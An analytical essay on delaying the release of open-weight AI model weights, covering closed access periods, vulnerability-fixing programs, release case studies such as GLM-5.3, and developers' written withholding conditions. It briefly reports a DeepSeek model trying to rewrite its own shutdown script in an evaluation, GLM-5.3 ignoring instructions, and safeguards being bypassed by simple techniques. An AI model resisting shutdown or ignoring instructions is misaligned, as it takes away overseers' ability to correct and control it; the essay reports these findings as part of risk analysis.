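Anthropic's new policy for software flaws, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, already works roughly like this. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the company aims to share details with defenders after 30 or 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days, with a possible extension of another seven. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally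 waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Silvanovich no longer considers this kind of post-patch wait meaningful, because attackers can work out the details from the patch.

For model weights, the hardest part of a hybrid is deciding what happens if the latest date arrives and defenders are not ready. Publishing anyway makes the deadline credible, which gives defenders a reason to hurry, and may be acceptable if the likely harm is limited. For a model above an absolute ceiling, automatic publication would be reckless because nobody could undo it. An outside reviewer could instead decide whether to extend the delay, but defenders who expect an extension have less reason to finish on time. The reviewer could reduce that problem by granting extensions only for specific unfinished work and publishing the reason and the new date.

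## Using the closed period

The value of a closed period depends on what developers, testers and defenders do while the weights are still private. If the people who could secure weak systems do nothing in that time, attackers will eventually download the model and use it to find the unfixed weaknesses.

### Thinking Machines' staged path

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab gave the fullest account of this work by an open-weight developer. The company first asks whether the model is safe, which includes what harmful tasks it can complete and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It then asks whether the surrounding ecosystem is ready. Readiness means several layers of defense, such as organizations that patch early or catch attacks in progress, and research into using AI to strengthen defenses at scale.

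The company acknowledges a tension between these aims. Defenders learn to protect themselves by working with capable models, but each new user might misuse them. Suppose each organization with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such failure is 5% with 50 organizations, 18% with 200, and 63% with 1,000.

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. It also wants the stages to be short enough that defensive lessons stay relevant. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, defenders could spend a six-month stage learning about a model that attackers no longer need. A developer still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and it may have commercial reasons to hurry or delay.

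### From testers to the public

Thinking Machines mentions vetting defenders, monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning as possible stages. Combined with outside testing, they could follow this order:

1. *Auditors* examine the weights in a secure environment. The developer continues only if it has a reasonable estimate of the worst a downloader could do.
2. *Vetted defenders* use the hosted model, with fewer safeguards than usual, to find and fix flaws. The developer widens access once its controls catch misuse and fixes are reaching important systems.
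3. *The public* gets monitored hosted access with full safeguards, and the developer looks for kinds of misuse that the testers missed.
4. *Selected customers* fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect their training data, test the altered models and shut down dangerous ones.
5. *Anyone* can download the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning is the closest test of open release, because customers change the model much as downloaders would. But a lack of misuse during this test is weak evidence of safety, because someone planning an attack has good reason to wait for the download instead of training a harmful version where the developer can see it.

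The developer can also harden the model during the closed period, though much of that protection will be lost when the weights are published. In April, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before using them on models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. This approach is sensible for a hosted service, but such safeguards aren't part of the weights. Filtering the training data has longer-lasting effects, but it requires training a new model, and a delay of a few weeks is too short for that. In a short closed period, the developer can do little more than adjust the finished model and test it again.

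### Choosing users and limiting what they can do

OpenAI and Anthropic both sort vetted security workers into tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a Blue tier for defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and a Red tier for advanced work, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors them and requires legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September 1, it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

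The choice of tier greatly affects how many hacking tasks a model completes. On OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, the specialized model in the Red tier completed 95.0%, while the general model in the Blue tier completed 2.0%. Anthropic introduced three tiers in October. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), safeguards in the defensive tier blocked 46 of 50 tasks in one cybersecurity test. Safeguards in the next tier up blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Above the defensive tier, safety therefore depends mainly on choosing who gets access and monitoring what they do.

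Defenders can also benefit from a model without using it directly. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Claude Security tool uses Mythos 5, a later model, to scan customers' own code and suggest fixes without exposing the model. OpenAI lets security companies build its models into their products but does not give those companies' customers direct access. An attacker who took over a customer's account might learn about that customer's security flaws, but would not get a general hacking tool. This limited risk makes it easier to extend a model's benefits to many organizations during a closed period.

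### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The largest early-access program so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also ran its own scans of open-source software. In June, OpenAI started a smaller program for open-source software, Patch the Planet, with the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives the program's results.

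| Program | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, April–July | At least 129,000 verified flaws | Outsiders cannot count them |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to November 2 | 37,966 candidates, of which Anthropic reported 5,087 | 629 patched |
| Patch the Planet | 1,885 issues | 661 patches written, 458 accepted |

The figures for flaws found are not directly comparable. The 129,000 comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. The model's severity ratings can also be too high. In May, Anthropic said that reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as serious ones.

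Companies working on their own software have had the clearest successes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that early access to a stronger model helped Mozilla find more flaws than it could have with a public one. Browsers usually update themselves, so the fixes probably reached most users quickly.

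The record for open-source software is weaker. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, while the patches accepted through Patch the Planet equal 24% of the issues found. One likely reason for the higher rate is the process that OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes, in which researchers first ask the maintainers about their priorities, then check the flaws and patches and remove duplicates before passing them on. The comparison is rough because the projects in OpenAI's program had agreed to take part.

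VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the company's dashboard, and found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) objects that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix their own products without announcing it.

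None of these totals shows how many fixes were installed, as Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard for its own count. More fixes also mean more work for the organizations that install them. One release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

When several groups scan the same software, its maintainers may receive reports of flaws that someone else has already found. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger on September 8 and 1,670 on November 2.

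The US government is trying to coordinate this work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities that the White House announced on July 14, 2026. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it, with voluntary help from industry. According to the law firm Steptoe, it is meant to prevent overlapping scans, confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that open-source providers are also taking part.

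If it works, Gold Eagle could help with the steps after discovery, where the companies' programs have struggled most. But there appear to be no public figures on the flaws it has helped to fix. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* noted that the public could not use it and that it was unclear who would be eligible. The executive order behind it gives a role to the director of the National Security Agency, which hacks foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so some maintainers abroad may hesitate to share unfixed flaws with Gold Eagle.

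### Who is left out

Small open-source teams often have more security findings than they can handle. OpenAI cites research showing that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers contributed over 90% of the code added in a year. Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026) reports will support patching as well as scanning. But the fund consists of credits, which volunteers cannot use to pay for time off work.

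Unchecked reports make the shortage worse because someone has to read even the ones that are rejected. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Hospitals have a different problem: they mostly run software made by other companies. A hospital usually needs its suppliers to fix their products and its own staff to install the updates without interrupting care, so access to an AI model would not help much. Healthcare, water and power were not well represented among the first Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, some of them in these industries, but also estimated that hundreds of thousands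 of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for those protecting essential services. The training and support may matter more than the access for a hospital with few security staff.

Defenders abroad depend on companies and governments that may not put them first. The new Glasswing partners came from more than 15 countries, but The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the EU cybersecurity agency's terms of access were apparently still under negotiation. By late June, OpenAI had arrangements with that agency and six countries, all wealthy US allies. It later offered access to Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025,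 including attacks on hospital systems. In many poorer countries, defenders might get nothing comparable until someone publishes the weights.

Sharing the findings can help people who never use the model. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had loosened its limits on sharing information outside Glasswing, after lawmakers and others warned that the limits could disadvantage smaller organizations. Partners still need to be careful with unfixed flaws, but they can warn others about attacks and share temporary protections before a patch is ready.

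### Evidence at the end of the period

Before publishing the weights, a developer should be able to show an outside reviewer:

- *Model tests:* results for the exact weights it plans to publish, including versions with the safeguards removed.
- *Fixes:* how many serious flaws defenders confirmed and patched, and how many important systems have installed the patches.
- *Coverage:* which kinds of organizations and countries received access or other help, and which important ones did not.
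- *Misuse:* what monitoring detected during hosted use, including attempts that got past the safeguards.
- *Alternatives:* whether attackers can now get a similar model elsewhere.
- *Plans for after release:* who will watch for misuse, warn defenders and help them respond once the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

Besides showing that the work is unfinished, a developer seeking an extension should identify the systems that still need protection, name who will protect them, and estimate how much safer they will be by the new date. It should also show that the missing protection matters for the abilities this model adds, and that attackers don't already have a good substitute for the model. If small maintainers or hospitals are the reason for the extension, they should receive staff, money or technical help during it.

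Extending the closed period may achieve very little unless open-source maintainers get extra help. At their average pace from May to November, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, even if it reported no more. In a 90-day extension, they would produce only about 290 patches.

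## Delays that developers have carried out

There are few well-documented cases of a developer announcing a model, withholding its weights and publishing them later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025, and Moonshot and Z.AI did it in 2026. xAI promised to do it with Grok 3. Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3 is the most informative case because the company named a specific dangerous ability as its reason and outsiders have since tested the published model.

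### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any passage of text, on February 14, 2019. That day it published a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It set no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

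OpenAI then published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, it shared the larger versions with research partners. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the model's writing, and a group at the Middlebury Institute trained the model on extremist texts.

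When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that people in the Cornell survey had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August. The Middlebury group had found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

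OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how a developer can compare a new version of a model with one that is already public. In a survey, people found text from the version released in August almost as convincing as text from the full model, so publishing the full model in November probably added little risk of more convincing fake text. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but that could be because the delay prevented harm or because the model was never very dangerous.

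Attackers also had a substitute before the delay ended. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica of the full model, 75 days before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan in order to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

### gpt-oss and Grok 3

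On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the following week's planned release of the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, 25 days later, on August 5, along with its study of what an attacker could do with it.

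OpenAI set a condition for ending this delay but no date. It published much of the evidence behind its decision, but no record of what the extra weeks had added. At least some of the biology tests were already over when Altman made his announcement. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open rival, on the same day, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep improving its model.

xAI's plan for Grok 3 had no stated connection to safety. On August 23, 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. xAI had launched Grok 3 in February 2025, so its weights would have come out roughly a year after the model itself. The six months ended in late February 2026, and it is unclear whether xAI published the weights by then.

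Open models trail closed ones by only months, so the weights of a year-old model would usually add little to what attackers could already download. Waiting a year before release is cautious in that respect, but it also means the weights would add little for defenders.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 (July 17 by some accounts) and published the weights on July 27, a date it had set in advance. It does not appear to have given a safety reason for the gap. When Z.AI announced a delay in August, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds.

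Kimi K3 was nevertheless a reasonable candidate for a safety review. CAISI found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities as of June, and scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks.

The eleven-day wait was commercially useful to Moonshot, because anyone who wanted the model had to get it from the company. Moonshot also waited twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so a closed period of about this length may now be routine for its main models.

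### Why Z.AI held back GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. In its launch post, which traeai quotes, the company wrote that the model's abilities could help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner but also created "clear dual-use risks". It was therefore "taking a staged approach to release", in which selected security partners would evaluate the model first. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI also planned to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards before publication.

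The test results that Z.AI published in its *GLM-5.3* model card show which abilities had changed most:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 105 | 29 | 36 | 216 |

The two-week delay mattered more for the ability to build attacks than for the ability to trigger known bugs. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved almost three times as many tasks as Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July 27, so attackers who relied on open models probably had no equal substitute during the delay. Headlines concentrated on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 beat the best closed models and Kimi K3 was only 4.5 points behind it. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, points out that CyberGym requires a model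 to trigger a known bug, which is easier than discovering a new one.

Z.AI wrote on the model card that this ability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had let the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. A developer that trains a model for such tasks can expect to need a security review and can prepare much of it before launch.

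### What happened during the two weeks

Z.AI described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Only the training would carry over to the published weights, and Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the weights.

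The company announced a program for defenders, Open Source Shield, to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to a model. It also opened a public register of flaws found with its GLM models, some of them in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. According to noze, the register contained 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects on August 18, including 1,097 rated critical or high.

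These findings are weak evidence of what the closed period achieved. The register already listed more than 2,400 of them on the day Z.AI announced the delay, so nearly all came from earlier work. Several organizations had submitted them, including the security firm Clouditera with 1,364, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities with another 537.

There appears to be no public count of how many of these flaws maintainers had fixed by August 28. By August 18, the register had disclosed the details of 53 and kept the other 2,383 under embargo. Some of the embargoed flaws may already have had patches. But if maintainers patched them at the same pace as the flaws Anthropic reported, they would have fixed only about 36 of the 2,383 in two weeks. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 on August 28 could have used it to find some of the same flaws in the same 269 projects.

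### The release on August 28

Z.AI published the weights on schedule, 14 days after the announcement. The model card gives detailed results for coding and hacking ability, but it doesn't include results from the security partners' evaluation or compare the safeguards before and after the two weeks. Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved. He thought it was more significant that a company known for publishing quickly had postponed a release over cyber ability.

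Under a new restriction in the license, companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that host the model for others must pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The review might lead large cloud companies to add filters and monitoring, but it would not stop attackers who run their own copies. It also gives Z.AI some control over its largest potential competitors in hosting.

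Hardware requirements slowed some users down. The uncompressed model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most compressed version Cornelißen lists takes up 217. He argued that anyone with suitable hardware could already have afforded a $20 subscription to a hosted model, so the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested. But he noted that no provider can block someone who runs the model privately. noze adds that one program can run GLM-5.2, a model of the same size, in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the rest from disk, though slowly.

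### What testers found afterwards

Later tests supported Z.AI's reason for the delay. On September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Lambert describes how Epoch AI's researchers used it in October to build a website that could take files from any visiting Firefox user's computer. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, which had not recorded a stronger result from an open model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

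The safeguards did much worse. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported on September 29 that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Nobody outside Z.AI and its partners appears to have tested the earlier version, so the two weeks of hardening may still have helped. But if the aim was to publish a model that would resist casual misuse, the delay seems to have failed.

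There is much less evidence about real attacks. In early October, more than a month after the release, Lambert saw little public sign that GLM-5.3 had changed much. By the end of the month he was less sure, partly because of a vulnerability known as PHP2Shell and a suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Neither is clearly connected to GLM-5.3. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

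Even a real effect would be hard to detect, because attackers rarely disclose which model they used. Attackers were also using open tools before GLM-5.3 was available. In the week of Z.AI's announcement, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### Safety measure or exclusive sales period

Wagner saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. He is well informed but not entirely independent, because Concordia AI later wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI. That framework is some evidence that Z.AI's interest in safety outlasted the launch, as is the company's decision to name a specific danger, which invited others to test for it.

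It is also plausible that Z.AI delayed the release for commercial reasons. For two weeks, customers could get GLM-5.3 only from Z.AI or its partners. Axios reported on the first day that only selected security partners had access, but noze wrote on August 18 that people could use the model through an API and described the settings in the model's public documentation. If Z.AI was already selling general access by then, the delay protected its hosting business from competitors while many people could already use the model.

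The delay was also good publicity. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* quotes Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie describing the model as "ready for cyber defense". Saying that a model is too capable to publish immediately conveys its ability more forcefully. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the arrangement "temporary guardrails", in contrast with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organizations register before using their most capable hacking models.

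Z.AI could have had both motives, and the length of the delay doesn't show which applied, since Moonshot waited eleven and twelve days without any known safety reason. The most useful evidence would be Z.AI's dated test results from before and after the hardening. If the published weights match those Z.AI was hosting on August 14, the company had not hardened the model itself. Records of who had access, and which cyber functions paying customers could use, would show whether the closed period limited the danger or only the competition.

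It is also unclear what Z.AI would have done if the assessment had gone badly. The company announced the publication date before the evaluation was finished, and it does not seem to have said which results would make it wait longer. Its next releases may help show whether the delay was for safety or commercial reasons. If Z.AI immediately publishes a model with no new dangerous abilities but holds back one that can build better attacks, safety is the likelier explanation. If every flagship model gets two weeks of hosted access first, the commercial explanation is more convincing.

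### The cases compared

| Model | Length of delay | Stated reason | Condition for ending | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 264 days | Fake news, spam and abuse | None at first; later, evidence from each stage | Yes, though OpenAI had promised only to revisit its strategy |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 25 days from postponement | More safety tests | Completion of the tests | Yes; OpenAI had set no new date |
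| Grok 3 | About a year from launch, as planned | No safety reason | A date, about six months after August 2025 | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 11 days | No known safety reason | A date | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 12 days | No known safety reason | A date | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 14 days | Hacking ability | A date, with security assessments before it | Yes on the date; Z.AI did not publish the assessments |

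These cases show that developers can keep promises of short delays with fixed end dates. Moonshot and Z.AI kept three such promises in 2026. Each delay lasted two weeks or less and probably did the companies little harm. A promise to withhold a leading model for six months while rivals publish theirs would be much harder to keep.

These delays are weaker evidence on whether a review can change the decision to publish. OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.AI all published the models they had delayed, and none is known to have extended a delay because of a bad test result. That may mean the models were safe enough, or that the companies had already decided to publish. The list also favors models that were published, because it would not include a developer that tested a model, found it too dangerous and quietly dropped its plans for open release.

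These cases also cannot show how much harm a delay prevents. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February 2019 or Z.AI had published GLM-5.3 on August 14, and the models differ too much to serve as controls for each other. Counting installed fixes would be more practical. If Z.AI had recorded how many of the 269 projects were running patched code on August 14 and again on August 28, outsiders would at least know how much protection the two-week delay had added.

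## Developers' written conditions for withholding weights

When Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3, outsiders could not tell which test results would have made it wait longer. If Z.AI had published a conditional commitment, they would have known, and they could later have checked whether the company kept it. DeepSeek published a detailed commitment of this kind on December 3, 2026, but the document was no longer on its website by the next day.

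### What makes a commitment checkable

Nobody can show that a developer has broken a promise to "release models responsibly", because almost any release might fit it. A checkable commitment settles seven points:

- *Trigger:* the result that makes the condition apply, such as a score on a named test or a comparison with a named model.
- *Test:* how the developer measures the model, including whether testers first remove its safeguards and retrain it.
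- *Decision-maker:* who rules on the result, and whether that person or group is also responsible for sales.
- *Consequence:* what the developer must then do, such as keep the weights private for 90 days.
- *Way back:* what would allow publication after all, such as a new test, installed fixes or a change to the model.
- *Publication:* which results and reasons the developer will make public, and when.
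- *Changes:* how the developer may alter the text, and whether a looser version can apply to a model it is already testing.

A developer can state its conditions for withholding weights in a short text. Suppose a developer promises to train a copy of each flagship model to stop refusing and to run the copy on a fixed set of 200 hacking tasks. If the copy solves more than 80, the head of safety must keep the weights private for at least 60 days, and longer if defenders have not yet patched an agreed list of programs. The developer publishes the score when it announces the model. Any change to these rules applies only to models whose training starts at least three months later. If the copy solved 95 tasks and the developer released the weights on day 20, the public could tell that it had broken its promise.

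If a developer's written condition doesn't name a test, the developer could respond to a bad result by choosing another test that is more likely to permit release. Unless the condition also limits changes, the developer could raise the threshold for withholding the weights from 80 tasks to 100 on the day a copy of the model solves 95.

Many developers have written longer and less definite policies. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, a 2024 meeting of governments and AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what these frameworks commit each company to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These commitments matter more now because new laws increasingly build the frameworks into their reporting requirements.

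### DeepSeek's risk areas and release channels

DeepSeek's document is a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company first reaffirms its commitment to open weights, then asks which release channel and conditions suit each model.

The policy covers four risk areas, which Guancha (观察者网) describes:

- *Cyberattacks:* the model's ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
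- *Chemical and biological risks:* whether the model makes such weapons easier to design, acquire, spread or use.
- *Harmful manipulation:* whether the model could persuade or deceive large populations, or sway people who make major decisions.
- *Loss of control:* whether the model could depart from its intended goals and escape human control.

DeepSeek offers models through hosted access and downloadable weights, and each needs its own approval. A model approved for hosting can therefore be available only as a hosted service while the decision about releasing its weights is pending.

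Evaluators have to assess what each model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. As an example, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that deceives them unprompted. This distinction is less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can change the model's tendencies with further training.

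DeepSeek also promises to test every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its servers. In an evaluation that it commissioned from Concordia AI, published in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Testing only the hosted model would therefore have understated the problem.

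As described, however, the test removes only the protections around the model. It may not include retraining the model to stop refusing, which greatly changed OpenAI's biology results for gpt-oss. DeepSeek could therefore pass a model that refuses dangerous requests during the test but stops refusing after someone downloads it and trains it for a few hours.

### Three tiers

DeepSeek assigns each model to one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and the other press accounts agree on the main conditions:

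- *L1:* the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may host it and publish the weights after the usual safety assessment.
- *L2:* the model equals or beats the best open-weight model but remains below the closed frontier. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which estimates how close the model comes to an unacceptable level of risk. It must also apply its mitigations strictly and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.
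- *L3:* the model equals or beats the frontier reference. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company records it internally. The ethics committee must approve these releases too.

The technology news site Zhidongxi (智东西) adds in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) that, for L2, DeepSeek should prefer mitigations that keep working after release. The company must also consider staged release. This is a weak requirement, since the company could discuss staged release briefly, reject it and still comply.

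Let c be a model's capability in one risk area, b that of the best open-weight model and f that of the frontier reference. The model is L1 if c < b, L2 if b ≤ c < f, and L3 if c ≥ f. The tiers do not overlap as long as the best open-weight model is behind the frontier reference. If it overtakes the reference, a model can meet the definitions of both L1 and L3.

This has already happened on one test, CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% in Z.AI's August results. With these two as the references, a new model scoring 84% would be weaker than the best open model but stronger than the closed one. On ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%, a model scoring 60% would clearly be L2. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, so its reviewers could resolve such conflicts sensibly, but they could also choose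 the test that gives the answer they prefer.

A model's tier can also fall while the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in January that matches the best closed one at hacking, which makes it L3. In March a closed rival releases something better, which would lower DeepSeek's model to L2. In May another developer publishes stronger open weights, which would lower DeepSeek's model to L1. If DeepSeek then reclassified the model, it could publish the weights it had withheld in January without changing them or doing a red-line analysis.

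Publishing in May might be reasonable, since attackers could already download the stronger model. But if that model was too dangerous to publish, DeepSeek would be relying on someone else's mistake to justify its own release. The policy partly addresses this by requiring DeepSeek's risk estimates to include a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. It is unclear whether a high cumulative estimate would stop an L1 release, or whether DeepSeek would reclassify a withheld model.

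The red lines do not change in response to rivals. They come from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, on which Tse and colleagues also based theirs. DeepSeek therefore uses relative comparisons to decide how much scrutiny a model needs and an absolute standard to decide whether an L2 or L3 model is safe enough. It is sensible to start with the comparison, which takes little effort, because the absolute judgment is hard.

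### A model that is weak in biology and strong in hacking

DeepSeek determines a model's tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). For example, a DeepSeek model that knows less biology than the best open-weight model but is as good at hacking as the best closed one would be L1 in biology and L3 in cyber.

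Averaging the scores across the four risk areas would have hidden a dangerous lead in one of them. A model that trailed the best open model by 20 points in biology, manipulation and loss of control but led it by 30 in hacking would be 7.5 points behind on average, and would look like an ordinary L1 release.

The biology result requires only the usual assessment, but the hacking result requires a red-line analysis, a recorded margin and the committee's approval. DeepSeek cannot release the weights separately for each area, so the strictest tier applies to the whole model. ChinaTechNews confirms that reaching the frontier in any one area triggers the L3 rule.

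If the analysis shows a sufficient margin, the committee can approve the release. If it shows that the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could also host the model in the meantime if the model passes the separate review for hosted access. The pause has no stated length, so the weights would be withheld indefinitely unless DeepSeek added a date or a milestone.

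The rule also restricts people who have no interest in hacking. A hospital that wanted to run the model on patient records could not download it, even though the model was unremarkable in every other risk area. DeepSeek might serve that hospital best by publishing a version with less hacking ability.

### The policy disappears

DeepSeek posted the document on its website on the evening of December 3, and Guancha noticed on December 4 that it was no longer there. By then, journalists were relying on copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek does not appear to have restored the document or explained its removal by December 5.

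DeepSeek may have removed the summary without abandoning the policy. It could have posted the summary too early, found a mistake or decided to revise it after some developers took it as a sign that the company would stop publishing weights. The ethics committee may still be applying the same rules, but outsiders can no longer be sure which rules apply to DeepSeek's next model.

The episode also shows a weakness in the policy's rules for changes. The ethics committee is supposed to review major revisions, but DeepSeek has not said whether the committee approved withdrawing the entire text, a larger change than most revisions. A promise to announce changes and keep old versions online would have avoided much of the confusion.

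### Meta, OpenAI and other American developers

Meta had set written conditions almost two years earlier in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025. The framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and set out three levels of risk. Meta promised to stop developing a model at the "critical" level. It would keep a "high" risk model private until mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate", and then it would release the model.

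These consequences were clearer than DeepSeek's, but the critical level applied only to a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe. The "substantially contribute" test in Meta's current framework covers more models but requires more judgment, because reviewers have to decide which contributions are substantial.

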